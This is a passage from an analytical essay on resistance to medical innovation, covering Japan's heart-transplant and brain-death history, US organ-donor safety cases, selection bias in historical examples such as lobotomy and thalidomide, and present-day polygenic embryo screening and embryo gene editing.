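Prosecutors never indicted Wada, although two later papers suggest that they did. According to a Reuters report from September 1970, printed in a New Zealand newspaper (The Press' *Transplant in Japan* (1970)), six Chinese herbalists filed a complaint in December 1968 that accused him of murder and of manslaughter through professional negligence. The Sapporo prosecutors studied it and decided not to indict him because they lacked evidence. Wada's obituary in The Japan Times (2011) also reported that prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. *Challenges in advanced heart failure care in Japan* (Miyashita, Alexandrino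 and colleagues, 2024) states that he was charged with murder. *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination* (Terunuma and Mathis, 2021) states that he was arrested and later acquitted, but no court could have acquitted him without an indictment. The Reuters report is better evidence than either paper because it was published at the time.

The decision showed only that prosecutors did not think they could prove a crime, but Wada treated it as proof that the operation had been lawful.

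Surgeons almost everywhere were stopping heart transplants, so the scandal alone doesn't explain why Japanese surgeons stopped. Ino found that the Japanese press mourned Miyazaki in late 1968 and turned against Wada only gradually. Hope for the operation lasted until August 1969, when Barnard's second patient, Philip Blaiberg, died 19 months after his transplant. Ino blames the collapse on distrust of doctors and despair about rejection. Japan differed from other countries after cyclosporine was introduced, when they resumed heart transplants and Japan waited until 1999.

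### What the law changed

During those years, Japanese doctors who took organs from brain-dead donors risked criminal complaints. In 1984, a patients' rights group filed a murder complaint over a combined kidney and pancreas transplant. *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking* (Sato, Akabayashi and Kai, 2005) traces the slow political response. The health ministry published criteria for diagnosing brain death in 1985, but said that doctors could not use them to declare a patient dead. In 1992, a government commission reported that most of its members thought Japanese society had accepted brain death. A minority disagreed, but both groups would allow transplants if the donor had clearly consented.

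The Organ Transplant Law of 1997 reflected this common ground. It counted brain death as death only for people who had agreed in writing to both donation and the diagnosis, and whose families did not object. A patient could therefore be legally dead while another with the same injuries was legally alive. Surgeons performed the first three heart transplants under the law in 1999. Sato and colleagues write that people stopped voicing strong opposition to the law after these successes.

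But few people became donors. Parliament revised the law in 2009, and from 2010 a family could consent if the patient had left no refusal. The revision also allowed children under 15 to donate. *In-hospital systems for organ donation after brain death in Japan* (Takaki, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports 86 brain-dead donors before the revision and a cumulative total of 1,064 by the end of 2024. The average rose from about seven a year to about 68.

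Families made the decision in 843 of these cases. Without them, the annual number of donors who had consented in writing rose only from about seven to about nine. The new consent rule therefore accounts for nearly all the growth, and the revision did not require anyone to change their mind about brain death. Some of the early growth replaced donations made after the heart had stopped. Kato reported in 2013 that these had fallen, leaving the total number of deceased donors roughly the same. Heart patients still benefited from the switch, and surgeons in Japan performed 115 heart transplants in 2023.

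Demand for organs in Japan still far exceeds supply. About 16,000 people are waiting for a transplant, and roughly 600 receive one each year. Heart patients waited an average of 1,877 days in 2022, more than five years.

### Culture, scandal or hospital capacity

Lock and the bioethicist Robert Veatch have traced Japan's resistance to accepting brain death as death to the country's religion and culture. Veatch pointed to Shinto. Other scholars pointed to the importance of the body and to the family's need to see for itself that a relative has died. This is hard to see when a brain-dead patient on a ventilator is warm and appears to breathe. Terunuma and Mathis add that Confucian tradition gives families the main say in a patient's care.

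Kato lists several reasons for doubt. Most Japanese cremate their dead, which fits poorly with the idea that they want to keep the body whole. Shinto and Japanese Buddhism give few clear instructions about medicine, and some surveys found majority support for brain death as early as the 1980s. Kato still thinks conscience influenced the law, because nearly every party let its members vote as they wished.

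Terunuma and Mathis describe South Korea's culture as Confucian, like Japan's, and South Korean law also recognizes brain death only for organ donation. Yet in 2022 South Korea had 7.88 deceased donors per million people, while Japan had 0.9 and the United States had 44.5. Culture might help explain why both Asian countries have fewer donors than the United States, but a shared Confucian tradition can't explain the nearly ninefold difference between South Korea and Japan.

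The usual alternative explanation is the Wada scandal, which clearly contributed to the complaints against doctors and to the caution of the 1997 law. But Muraoka, who thinks Wada killed both young men, suspects the case had little influence on heart transplantation itself. Sato and colleagues also found that both support for and opposition to transplants from brain-dead donors grew in the 1980s and 1990s, as more people formed an opinion. Those people were presumably influenced by more than memories of 1968.

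Takaki and colleagues blame hospitals more than the public. In March 2024, 465 of the 906 hospitals the government allows to handle brain-dead donors lacked a fully developed system for doing so. Staff shortages, missing equipment and strict testing rules make donation difficult. Hospitals that have a donor less than once a year also get little practice.

Their figures for 2023 show where donations are lost. That year, 4,412 patients died after reaching a condition that might have been brain death. Doctors clinically diagnosed brain death in 1,363 and informed roughly 1,113 families about donation, and 105 patients became donors. If hospitals had diagnosed every case and informed every family, and donation had followed at the same rate, there would have been about 416 donors. With hospital practice unchanged, there would have been about 440 if 39.5 percent of the informed families had agreed,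 which is the share of people who said in a 2021 government poll that they would like to donate.

Both calculations are rough, because some patients are medically unsuitable and people may not do what they tell pollsters they would. Still, they suggest that families' reluctance matters about as much as hospital capacity. Takaki and colleagues give it less weight. The two causes are also connected. A law that treats brain death as death only for donors gives doctors little reason to test for it routinely, and a doctor who fears a complaint may not raise the subject.

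### Donor safety in the United States

The United States has had a legal definition of brain death for decades, but its doctors have recently returned to something like Barnard's original method. In donation after circulatory death, the patient usually has a catastrophic brain injury but is not brain-dead. Doctors withdraw life support, wait for the heart to stop, then wait longer to make sure it does not restart by itself. Galeone and colleagues report general agreement on five minutes, but the required wait in Europe varies from two to 30 minutes. Doctors in Denver waited 75 seconds for two infant donors between 2004 and 2007.

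These waits matter because the law requires the loss of circulation to be irreversible, yet a surgeon may later restart the same heart in someone else. Defenders answer that the donor's circulation has ended for good, whatever happens to the heart. This is harder to argue when a team uses a pump to restart blood flow inside the donor's body, a technique the American College of Physicians asked hospitals to pause in 2021.

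The dispute that reached the public was more about carelessness than definitions. In July 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services published an investigation of an organization that arranges organ donations in and around Kentucky. The investigation reviewed 351 cases in which someone authorized a donation that did not go ahead. It found worrying features in 103 of them, and at least 28 patients might not have been dead when organ recovery began. In one 2021 case, staff prepared a man for surgery although he was showing signs of waking up. Because none of these donations went ahead, the cases can't show how often something went wrong in completed ones, but they were close to what people fear when they refuse to sign a donor card.

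In the week after the news, about 170 people a day removed their names from the national donor registry, ten times as many as in the same week of 2024, according to Donate Life America, the nonprofit that runs it. That count excludes the state registries, where most Americans sign up when they get a driver's license, and one week of removals does not prove a lasting decline. In September 2025 the department announced that it would remove a Miami organization from the donation system for unsafe practices. Removing a bad provider may restore confidence, or it may convince more people that their worries were justified.

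### Trust and a new idea of death

Trust in the providers has the strongest support of the eight factors in this case. British kidney donations fell after heart transplants failed, and Americans left the donor registry over cases in which no organs had been taken. Donors and their families cannot check a diagnosis of death, so they have to rely on the people who make it.

The need for a legal concept of brain death slowed transplantation, but less directly than the long argument over it suggests. Barnard operated without the concept, and Japan eventually allowed heart transplants without applying it to everyone. The concept caused the most trouble where people already suspected that doctors were too eager for organs. Surgeons' control over the diagnosis was part of the same problem. Both Hoffenberg and Wada's critics objected to surgeons waiting for organs from patients who might still live,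 and barring transplant surgeons from the diagnosis answers that objection better than a new definition of death does. In this respect their resistance was informative, as Bauer would expect.

Transplantation revived once cyclosporine worked and people could see the benefit, but the recipient gets that benefit while the donor bears any danger. That may be why, as results improved, surgeons and public money arrived faster than donors. Cost and access also mattered, as in the British dispute over funding and Japan's unprepared hospitals.

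Kato judges that Japan's two definitions of death have done more good than harm, because they let people who disagree about death live under the same law. Patients who wait five years for a heart have reason to disagree. The 1997 compromise settled most of the political conflict, but the number of donors grew substantially only after 2010, when Parliament let families decide for patients who had never said what they wanted.

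## Whether accepted innovations are a fair sample

In 1970, when most hospitals had given up heart transplants, the operation looked like a failure. If cyclosporine had not worked, few people would now cite Barnard's critics as an example of mistaken resistance. Inoculation, anesthesia, contraception and transplantation are the usual examples because they succeeded. Because of this selection bias, they can't show how often resistance to a new treatment turns out to be mistaken.

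### How forgetting distorts the record

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose people resisted 100 innovations, of which 40 proved good and 60 bad. People remember 36 of the good ones, because most are still in use, but only six of the bad ones, because most disappeared. Of the 42 remembered cases, 86 percent were good, compared with 40 percent of the original 100.

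The size of the error depends on how much better people remember the good innovations. Let *s* be the share of remembered cases that were good, and let *r* be how many times likelier people are to remember a good innovation than a bad one. The true share is then

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

In the example, *r* is 9 because people remember 90 percent of the good innovations and 10 percent of the bad ones. If *r* were 3, the same remembered cases would imply a true share of 67 percent. Nobody knows what *r* is for medicine.

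Knowing the true share would still not be enough to judge whether resistance was a useful warning, because that also depends on how welcomed innovations turned out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 resisted innovations proved good, compared with 80 of 100 welcomed ones. Resisted innovations would then be three times as likely to be bad, so resistance would be worth heeding even though it was wrong 40% of the time. If only 40 of the welcomed innovations had proved good, resistance would not have helped people identify the bad ones. A fair record therefore has to include harmful practices that met too little resistance.

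### Lobotomy and radium tonics

In November 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz and the surgeon Pedro Almeida Lima began destroying connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain in people with mental illness. By February they had operated on 20 patients. Moniz reported that 14 had improved and none had died, but he had followed them for ten weeks at most. José de Matos Sobral Cid, whose hospital had supplied the first patients, said in July 1936 that they came back "diminished".

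The operation, later known as lobotomy, spread anyway. In *From lobotomy to connectomics*, González, Rumià and colleagues (2026) put the total at up to 60,000 procedures. They describe how the American neurologist Walter Freeman promoted it for loosely defined conditions and sometimes performed it without a neurosurgeon present. Moniz shared the Nobel Prize in 1949, the year American lobotomies peaked at 5,074.

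Jansson (1998), in *Controversial Psychosurgery Resulted in a Nobel Prize*, cites a survey of more than 10,000 patients who had the operation in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954. Of the 9,284 the researchers followed up, 41 percent had recovered or greatly improved, 2 percent had become worse and 4 percent, or about 370 people, had died. *Family influence and psychiatric care* questions the rate of improvement because the survey came too early to assess long-term effects. More basically, the figures include no comparison with similar patients who did not have the operation, some of whom would have improved anyway. Patients described as "improved" could also have lost something serious, as in the case of a mother who said of her daughter, "She is with me in body but her soul is in some way lost."

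Jansson sees no reason for indignation about lobotomy, because doctors in the 1940s had no effective treatment for schizophrenia and mental hospitals were overcrowded. This explains why doctors tried the operation, but it does not show that it did more good than harm. Surgeons largely gave it up after chlorpromazine, the first effective drug for schizophrenia, arrived in 1952. The Soviet Union had already banned lobotomy in 1950, so officials who took the critics seriously could stop it without waiting for a replacement.

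Radium tonics met even less resistance. Between about 1925 and 1930, the businessman William Bailey sold more than 400,000 bottles of Radithor, a radium solution, at a dollar each, according to ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*. The steel executive Eben Byers started taking it in December 1927 on a doctor's recommendation. He felt invigorated at first and drank about three bottles a day for two years. Then his teeth began to fall out, and most of his jaw had to be removed. In December 1931 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Bailey to stop calling Radithor harmless, and Byers died the following year.

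The medical profession had helped make radium respectable. *Radon Sources and Associated Risk in Terms of Exposure and Dose* notes that the American Medical Association included radium salts in its list of new remedies. Officials had worried about radioactive water, but for the wrong reason. An early notice in *Topics of Public Interest* reports that the US Department of Agriculture called such water fraudulent because it lost 90 percent of its radioactivity within 12 days of bottling. Bailey's product did not have that defect. He offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove that a bottle contained less radium than he claimed, and nobody did.

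Visible benefit did much to win acceptance for ether and smallpox vaccination, and it helped these harmful treatments too. Hospital staff saw calmer patients, and Byers felt stronger. A forecaster can therefore expect people to accept an enhancement quickly if they notice an early benefit, but their acceptance will be poor evidence that it is safe. Eugenic sterilization was another harmful practice that too few people resisted, although its supporters could not point to any benefit for the person sterilized.

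### Thalidomide in the United States

Officials sometimes resisted a harmful product in time. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain, where doctors also gave it for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, judged the safety data inadequate. Early in 1961 she read a British report of nerve damage in patients who took the drug, and she asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. The company pressed her repeatedly to approve the drug, but she kept refusing.

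In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to birth defects. Around 10,000 babies worldwide had been born with shortened limbs or other damage. Seventeen of them were born in the United States, even though Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors there.

Kelsey objected that Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe, and she was right on the evidence she had. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects. The thousands of affected children in countries that approved it give a good idea of what her caution prevented.

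But stories like Kelsey's are a selected sample too. President Kennedy gave her a medal, whereas nobody knows the names of patients who died waiting for a good drug that an overcautious official held back. Thalidomide also shows how hard it can be to sort innovations into good and bad. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it.

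### Human reproductive cloning

Restriction seems to have stopped human reproductive cloning almost completely. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb from 277 attempts. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that most countries have banned cloning to produce a child. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

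Sandberg thinks the bans on human cloning worked simply because very few people want to clone themselves. Cloning is also dangerous. Chinese scientists who announced the birth of two cloned macaques in 2018 had implanted 79 embryos in 21 females to produce them. A ban on something unsafe that hardly anyone wants is easy to keep, so cloning does not show that resistance could hold back a safe and popular enhancement. But some people might have wanted a clone if they had not shared the revulsion that Kass described, so moral disapproval may be part of the reason demand is low.

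The success of the bans may also be temporary. In 1990 Japan had gone 22 years without a heart transplant, and an observer might reasonably have concluded that resistance had stopped the operation there. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", the idea that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. No ban so far could refute this, because a defender can always answer that the ban may still fail.

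### Two attempts at a wider sample

Two projects have collected cases in which people held a technology back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching written work, then choose a promising one to study.

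AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that have been investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case, but nobody had investigated it when the list last changed in October 2023.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) concludes that social norms can restrain even very valuable technologies, especially when governments back the norms with enforceable rules. Scientists have particular influence early on. Restrictions can also prolong themselves. For example, opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but the evidence is lacking partly because they have blocked experiments.

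The challenge trials may supply the example of harmful delay that Dwyer found missing from Pinker's op-ed. Korzekwa estimates that challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Yet researchers ran the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The time saved would have depended on how quickly manufacturers and regulators acted on the results.

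Korzekwa's main doubt is about who would have profited. A vaccine company might have earned little more by selling its product a month earlier, in which case it gave up less than the benefit to society suggests. How the cases were chosen is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a success rate. AI Impacts looks for technologies that people resisted successfully, while Pinker listed treatments that overcame resistance. Combining the lists would not produce a fair sample, because neither AI Impacts nor Pinker counted all the cases they chose from.

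Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered a larger, preliminary list of about 160 cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need investigation. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people underestimate how often restraint has happened because they remember dangerous weapons that were built better than those that weren't. People may also wrongly assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

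The most useful example in his essay is nuclear weapons. Governments considered or began roughly 31 to 38 weapons programs, and most ended without a bomb. Because this count includes the programs that succeeded, we can calculate how often programs ended without a bomb, which we couldn't do from a list of abandoned projects. However, governments gave up nuclear weapons for military and diplomatic reasons that have little to do with why a patient refuses a treatment.

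Maas also includes delays that involved no resistance, such as the thousands of years weavers went without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody had thought of it. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the idea that gasoline cars were more masculine, but weak batteries could explain it too, and he acknowledges that motives are hard to establish. Even the facts of a famous case can be doubtful. Sandberg finds little evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing and suspects that Europeans told the story to explain why the empire seemed backward, which is a reason for caution about Juma's example of rulers who opposed printing the Koran.

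### What makes a comparison informative

A past innovation is a good guide to a new one if the same causes are likely to affect both. Similar rhetoric is much weaker evidence. *Gottlieb Burckhardt and Egas Moniz* (Kotowicz, 2005) compares two brain operations that met similar hostility but had different fates. Burckhardt, a Swiss psychiatrist, operated on six mentally ill patients in 1888 and 1889. Colleagues condemned him, and he gave up. Moniz's results got an equally cold reception in Paris in 1936, yet doctors in several countries soon copied his operation.

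Kotowicz finds that medical opinion had become less favorable by Moniz's time, since the belief that mental illness is a brain disease was more common in Burckhardt's day. He gives more weight to two other causes of Moniz's acceptance. Moniz reported better results, whereas one of Burckhardt's patients had died and others had seizures. Neurologists and neurosurgeons had also become interested in treating mental illness. Comparing only what the critics said would miss both causes.

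Researchers should also choose their cases before they know how each one turned out. For example, a historian could take every new drug application the FDA received in 1960 and ask experts to grade the objections without telling them what happened next. The sample would contain thalidomide, some useful drugs and many forgotten ones. Neither Pinker's list nor the critics' appeal to eugenics comes from a sample like this.

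Finally, the comparison should lead to a prediction that could be proved wrong, unlike "resistance will eventually fade", since any resistance that remains may fade later. The Catholics who told Gallup in 1965 that their church would approve birth control within five years had set a deadline, so by 1970 it was clear they were wrong. A forecast about enhancement should likewise specify a date, a place and a kind of acceptance.

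### Whether a biased sample can still refute objections

A defender of the argument from history can accept all of this and reply that even a biased sample shows which objections were weak. The reply works against objections that rest on a universal principle, such as that interfering with a natural process is always wrong. Anyone who accepts ether or the pill must abandon or qualify that principle, however many other innovations failed.

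However, many objections to enhancement are claims about what tends to happen, which a list of successes can't refute. Later experience did not support Douglass's warning of delayed harm from inoculation, or the fear that ether in labor would impair children's minds. But a warning of delayed harm would have been right about Radithor, and Sobral Cid's complaint that Moniz's operation damaged patients' personalities was often right.

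The defender's reply therefore justifies discounting the bare complaint that something is unnatural, but not a warning about delayed or permanent harm. Such warnings have sometimes been right, and a list of successes leaves out those cases.

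## Embryo selection and gene editing: which historical factors carry over

Eben Byers learned within a few years that Radithor was harming him. Parents who choose an embryo for its predicted IQ will wait decades to learn whether the prediction was right, and the child, who is most affected, will have had no say in the choice. With gene editing, a mistake could also pass to the parents' grandchildren.

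### How a laboratory scores an embryo

Older genetic tests, as Porneso explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026), look for an extra chromosome or a mutation in a single gene. They can be close to certain, since a child with two copies of the sickle cell mutation will have the disease. Height, heart disease and intelligence depend on thousands of variants, most with a tiny effect. To build a polygenic score, researchers compare the DNA and traits of very large numbers of adults and estimate a weight for each variant. An embryo's score is then

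*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

where *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and *w* is that variant's weight.

NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes how technicians at Herasight's laboratory in North Carolina extract DNA from a couple's blood or saliva and from a few cells of each embryo, then copy and sequence it. Software then calculates each embryo's scores. Herasight also offers a computational method, ImputePGTA, that doesn't require the specialized laboratory procedures, so ordinary IVF clinics can use the service.

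In *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, Komando (2026) says that Nucleus scans embryos with AI. Calling this AI is fair if the term includes statistical learning. Computers use large databases to estimate the weight of each genetic variant, and they can fill in parts of a genome that the laboratory did not read. The rest is ordinary IVF, and the parents choose the embryo.

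Orchid reports only health risks. Herasight adds height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus further adds eye color, baldness, acne and left-handedness. Nucleus also screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Nucleus's plan costs about $40,000 including IVF, according to D'Agostino. The LessWrong post *The Practical Guide to Superbabies* lists Herasight's standard product at $50,000 without IVF and a version that leaves out IQ at $20,000. By May 2026 the companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents.

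### The expected gain in IQ

Suppose that parents have *n* embryos and choose the one with the highest IQ score. On average, the child's IQ will exceed that of an embryo picked at random by

*G* = 15 × *b* × *E*ₙ / √2

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *b* measures how strongly the score predicts IQ differences between siblings. *E*ₙ is how far the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. This distance is 1.16 standard deviations for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by √2 because siblings' scores vary less than those of unrelated people.

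*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, which describes Herasight's score, reports an effect of 0.406 in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The score explained 16.4 percent of the variation in results on a short reasoning test, with a margin of error of one to two percentage points. If the effect is as strong between siblings, choosing among five embryos would gain 5.0 IQ points. Herasight's own estimate is six points, according to Astral Codex Ten. It is probably higher because the company corrects for errors in the short test.

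Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, a study from King's College London, reports that the best published prediction explains 11 percent of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. It also found that about half of the predictive power came from differences between families, which don't help in choosing between siblings. If that halves *b*, choosing among five embryos yields about two points.

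Many embryos also fail to become babies. *PEStimate*, a 2026 tool for calculating the benefits of screening, therefore counts potential births instead of embryos. If only two of the five embryos could survive to birth, the gain on Herasight's score falls from 5.0 points to 2.4.

Advertised figures need the same care. Fechtel reports that a Herasight scientist promised a gain of "up to 9 points" in IQ. The company estimates a gain of six points from choosing among five embryos, and on that estimate a gain of nine would take about 15 embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest instead of a random one gains only about seven points.

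Even if embryo selection does raise IQ on average, the average gain is a poor predictor of how any one child will compare with a sibling. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a typical figure, and choosing among five embryos adds five points on average, the selected child would have a higher IQ than an unselected sibling about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without selection.

The weights may also go out of date. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out that researchers estimate them from today's adults, and the link between genes and a trait can change with the environment. Selecting for one trait can also shift another. Geneticists have warned, for example, that choosing embryos for educational attainment could raise the risk of bipolar disorder.

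### Editing human embryos at Columbia

Selection is limited to the embryos a couple has, while editing could in principle give an embryo a variant that neither parent carries. The first CRISPR tools cut both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos often repair such cuts badly, losing large pieces of a chromosome or all of it. Base editors nick only one strand and change a single letter.

In June 2026 a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported using a base editor on human zygotes, or one-cell embryos (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*). The team changed one gene that affects cholesterol and two that affect blood. When they injected the editor as a protein, 61 percent of the cells they examined had the intended cholesterol edit in both copies of the gene, 23 percent in one copy and 16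 percent in neither. About a third of those embryos developed normally for several days. When they instead injected RNA instructions for making the editor, none of the 19 embryos got past the first few cell divisions.

Seven of nine embryos were mosaic, meaning their cells did not all carry the same edit. Mosaicism is hard to detect because clinics test cells from the outer layer, which forms the placenta, rather than the cells that form the fetus. The guide molecule for the blood genes also led the editor to make unintended edits at 11 of 14 suspected sites. At the worst site, 37 percent of the DNA readings had one. Some sites matched the target so loosely that the usual computer searches would have missed them.

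The June manuscript reported no large deletions in 124 samples from 40 embryos, too few to rule out a rate of a few percent. By September, when the study appeared in *Nature*, the team had found some large deletions. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* says that they were much rarer than with CRISPR, but quotes Egli as saying that it is "currently not possible" to safely edit embryos to have healthy children.

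Most couples at risk of passing on a disease such as sickle cell can test their embryos and use a healthy one, so they don't need gene editing. The best medical case for editing is for couples who have too few healthy embryos. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* adds another argument for editing, which is that patients treated with gene therapy can still pass on the mutation.

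AI matters less to gene editing than to embryo scoring. It would become essential if someone tried to raise intelligence by editing many variants at once, because they would need polygenic predictions to choose which ones to change.

### IVF as the closest precedent

The companies answer their critics by noting that people condemned IVF too, and many experts did have doubts about it. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and the gynecologist Patrick Steptoe, partly because it wanted safety tests in primates first. That year Kass argued in a medical journal that IVF would be an unethical experiment on a child who could not consent to the risk.

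Louise Brown was born healthy in England on July 25, 1978, and the Gallup poll that found 60 percent approval came a month later. The visible benefit of a healthy birth can explain that result, but familiarity with IVF's use cannot, because hardly anyone had used it yet. The size of the change since 1969 is uncertain because the 1969 Harris poll asked a different question.

Britain and the United States then regulated IVF very differently. In 1984, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that the government license clinics and forbid research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilization. Opponents wanted stricter limits, and in 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research. The bill failed only because it ran out of time. Parliament adopted most of Warnock's scheme in 1990, and a national authority has licensed clinics since 1991.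 Britons therefore came to accept IVF under strict limits, as Bauer's account of resistance would predict.

In the United States, a federal ethics board judged IVF research acceptable in 1979, but the government let the board lapse and funded no such research. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. The lack of federal funding left IVF to private clinics, with little national oversight beyond a 1992 law on reporting success rates. Americans accepted IVF anyway, so widespread use did not require strict regulation. The same light oversight now lets companies sell polygenic screening of embryos.

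The objection to IVF that has lasted is, as with abortion, about harm to another being. The Catholic Church condemned IVF in 1987 and still does, partly because clinics discard embryos. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 82 percent of Americans called IVF morally acceptable, but only 49 percent said the same of destroying leftover embryos. In February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several clinics stopped treatment until the legislature passed a law protecting them a few weeks later.

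IVF is an imperfect precedent for embryo screening because it gave infertile couples a baby they could not otherwise have had. A fertile couple who use IVF only to screen embryos could have had a child without it, so they gain only a small change in the odds of the traits they screen for.

### Why abstract and concrete answers differ

In the study by Awad and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, one group of Americans said which tests they would want and another group chose between embryos. The results for heart disease and low IQ suggest that people mind screening for traits less when they have to choose. Two further attributes make the pattern clearer:

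| | Willing to test | Fall in chance of choosing an embryo at raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behavior | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Vision impairment is a medical condition, yet people avoided it much less than low IQ or antisocial behavior. They seem to have judged each attribute by how much it would affect a child's life, whether or not it was medical. A sample of 623 adults in China showed the same pattern.

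Awad attributes the difference between the two groups to "deliberate ignorance", according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute. People may prefer not to know something they would act on if they knew it. The two groups also faced different choices. Someone who refuses a test leaves the matter to chance, but the people choosing an embryo already had the information, and ignoring it would have meant accepting a higher risk for no benefit. Because different people did each task, the study does not show that anyone contradicted themselves.

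The wording of survey questions also matters. The study found 61 percent open to testing for non-medical traits. In a 2024 survey described in Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*, only about a third approved of predicting such traits. In another survey, 43 percent would screen for intelligence, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Awad and colleagues think much of the gap may exist because they asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier researchers asked about selecting for high IQ. Avoiding a low IQ sounds like preventing a disability, even when the same score is used to select for a high one.

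The senior author, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, concludes that policy should consider how a trait affects a child's life instead of whether it counts as medical. He has argued since 2001 that parents should select the child with the best prospects. That view could have biased the study, but the journal accepted the design before the team collected any data. A bigger problem with his conclusion is that a law can have purposes other than matching what individual parents want, such as preventing a competition that leaves most of them no better off.

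### Law and alliances

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent transmission by washing the sperm, so the editing put healthy embryos at risk for little benefit. A third edited child was born later, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The experiment was arguably an attempt at enhancement, because it aimed to give the children a resistance to HIV that most people lack.

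In May 2025, three organizations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. They cited safety, which Pinker also accepted as a ground for restriction. They may also have been protecting their own interests, since another scandal could turn the public against gene therapy for existing patients, much as failed heart transplants hurt kidney donation in Britain.

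Since late 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress must renew the ban in each spending law, so it could lapse without a repeal vote. Privately funded laboratory research remains legal. Alexis Komor, who helped invent base editing, said after the Columbia work that "the cat's out of the bag", according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that she called the Columbia work a gateway to enhancement and that Nucleus supported the research. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes another company, Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease genes outweigh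 the risks.

British law permits embryo editing in licensed research, and a team led by the University of Cambridge (2026) used base editing to study a gene that embryos need to develop. Placing an edited embryo in a womb is a crime. Clinics may test embryos only for approved conditions, so they cannot select embryos by polygenic score. But patients can ask for their embryos' genetic data and send it to an American company, and methods like ImputePGTA make this easier.

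The British debate in 2026 has brought together critics who agree on little else. In July *The Guardian*, a left-leaning newspaper, warned against lifting the ban on gene-edited people, and the Christian Institute, an evangelical campaign group, publicized the warning in *‘Clamour to tinker with human germline must be resisted’*. In September the science writer Philip Ball attacked embryo selection in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, published in a liberal magazine.

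American opponents are similarly mixed. Religious conservatives object to ranking and discarding embryos, and The Federalist's *Poll* (2025) adds that screening would turn parents from recipients of a gift into consumers, which is close to Sandel's argument. Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society fears a project to mass-produce a superior form of humanity. Medical geneticists mostly say the scores aren't good enough yet. Better scores would satisfy many of the geneticists but none of the other opponents. Safe editing might divide opponents of abortion, since some could prefer repairing an embryo to discarding it.

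Supporters include the companies, technology investors such as Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, free-market commentators and some philosophers. Patients may be their most persuasive allies. Christian Ward, a tax accountant with type 1 diabetes, told NPR that he signed up with Nucleus mainly because he did not want a child of his to have the disease.

### The eight factors

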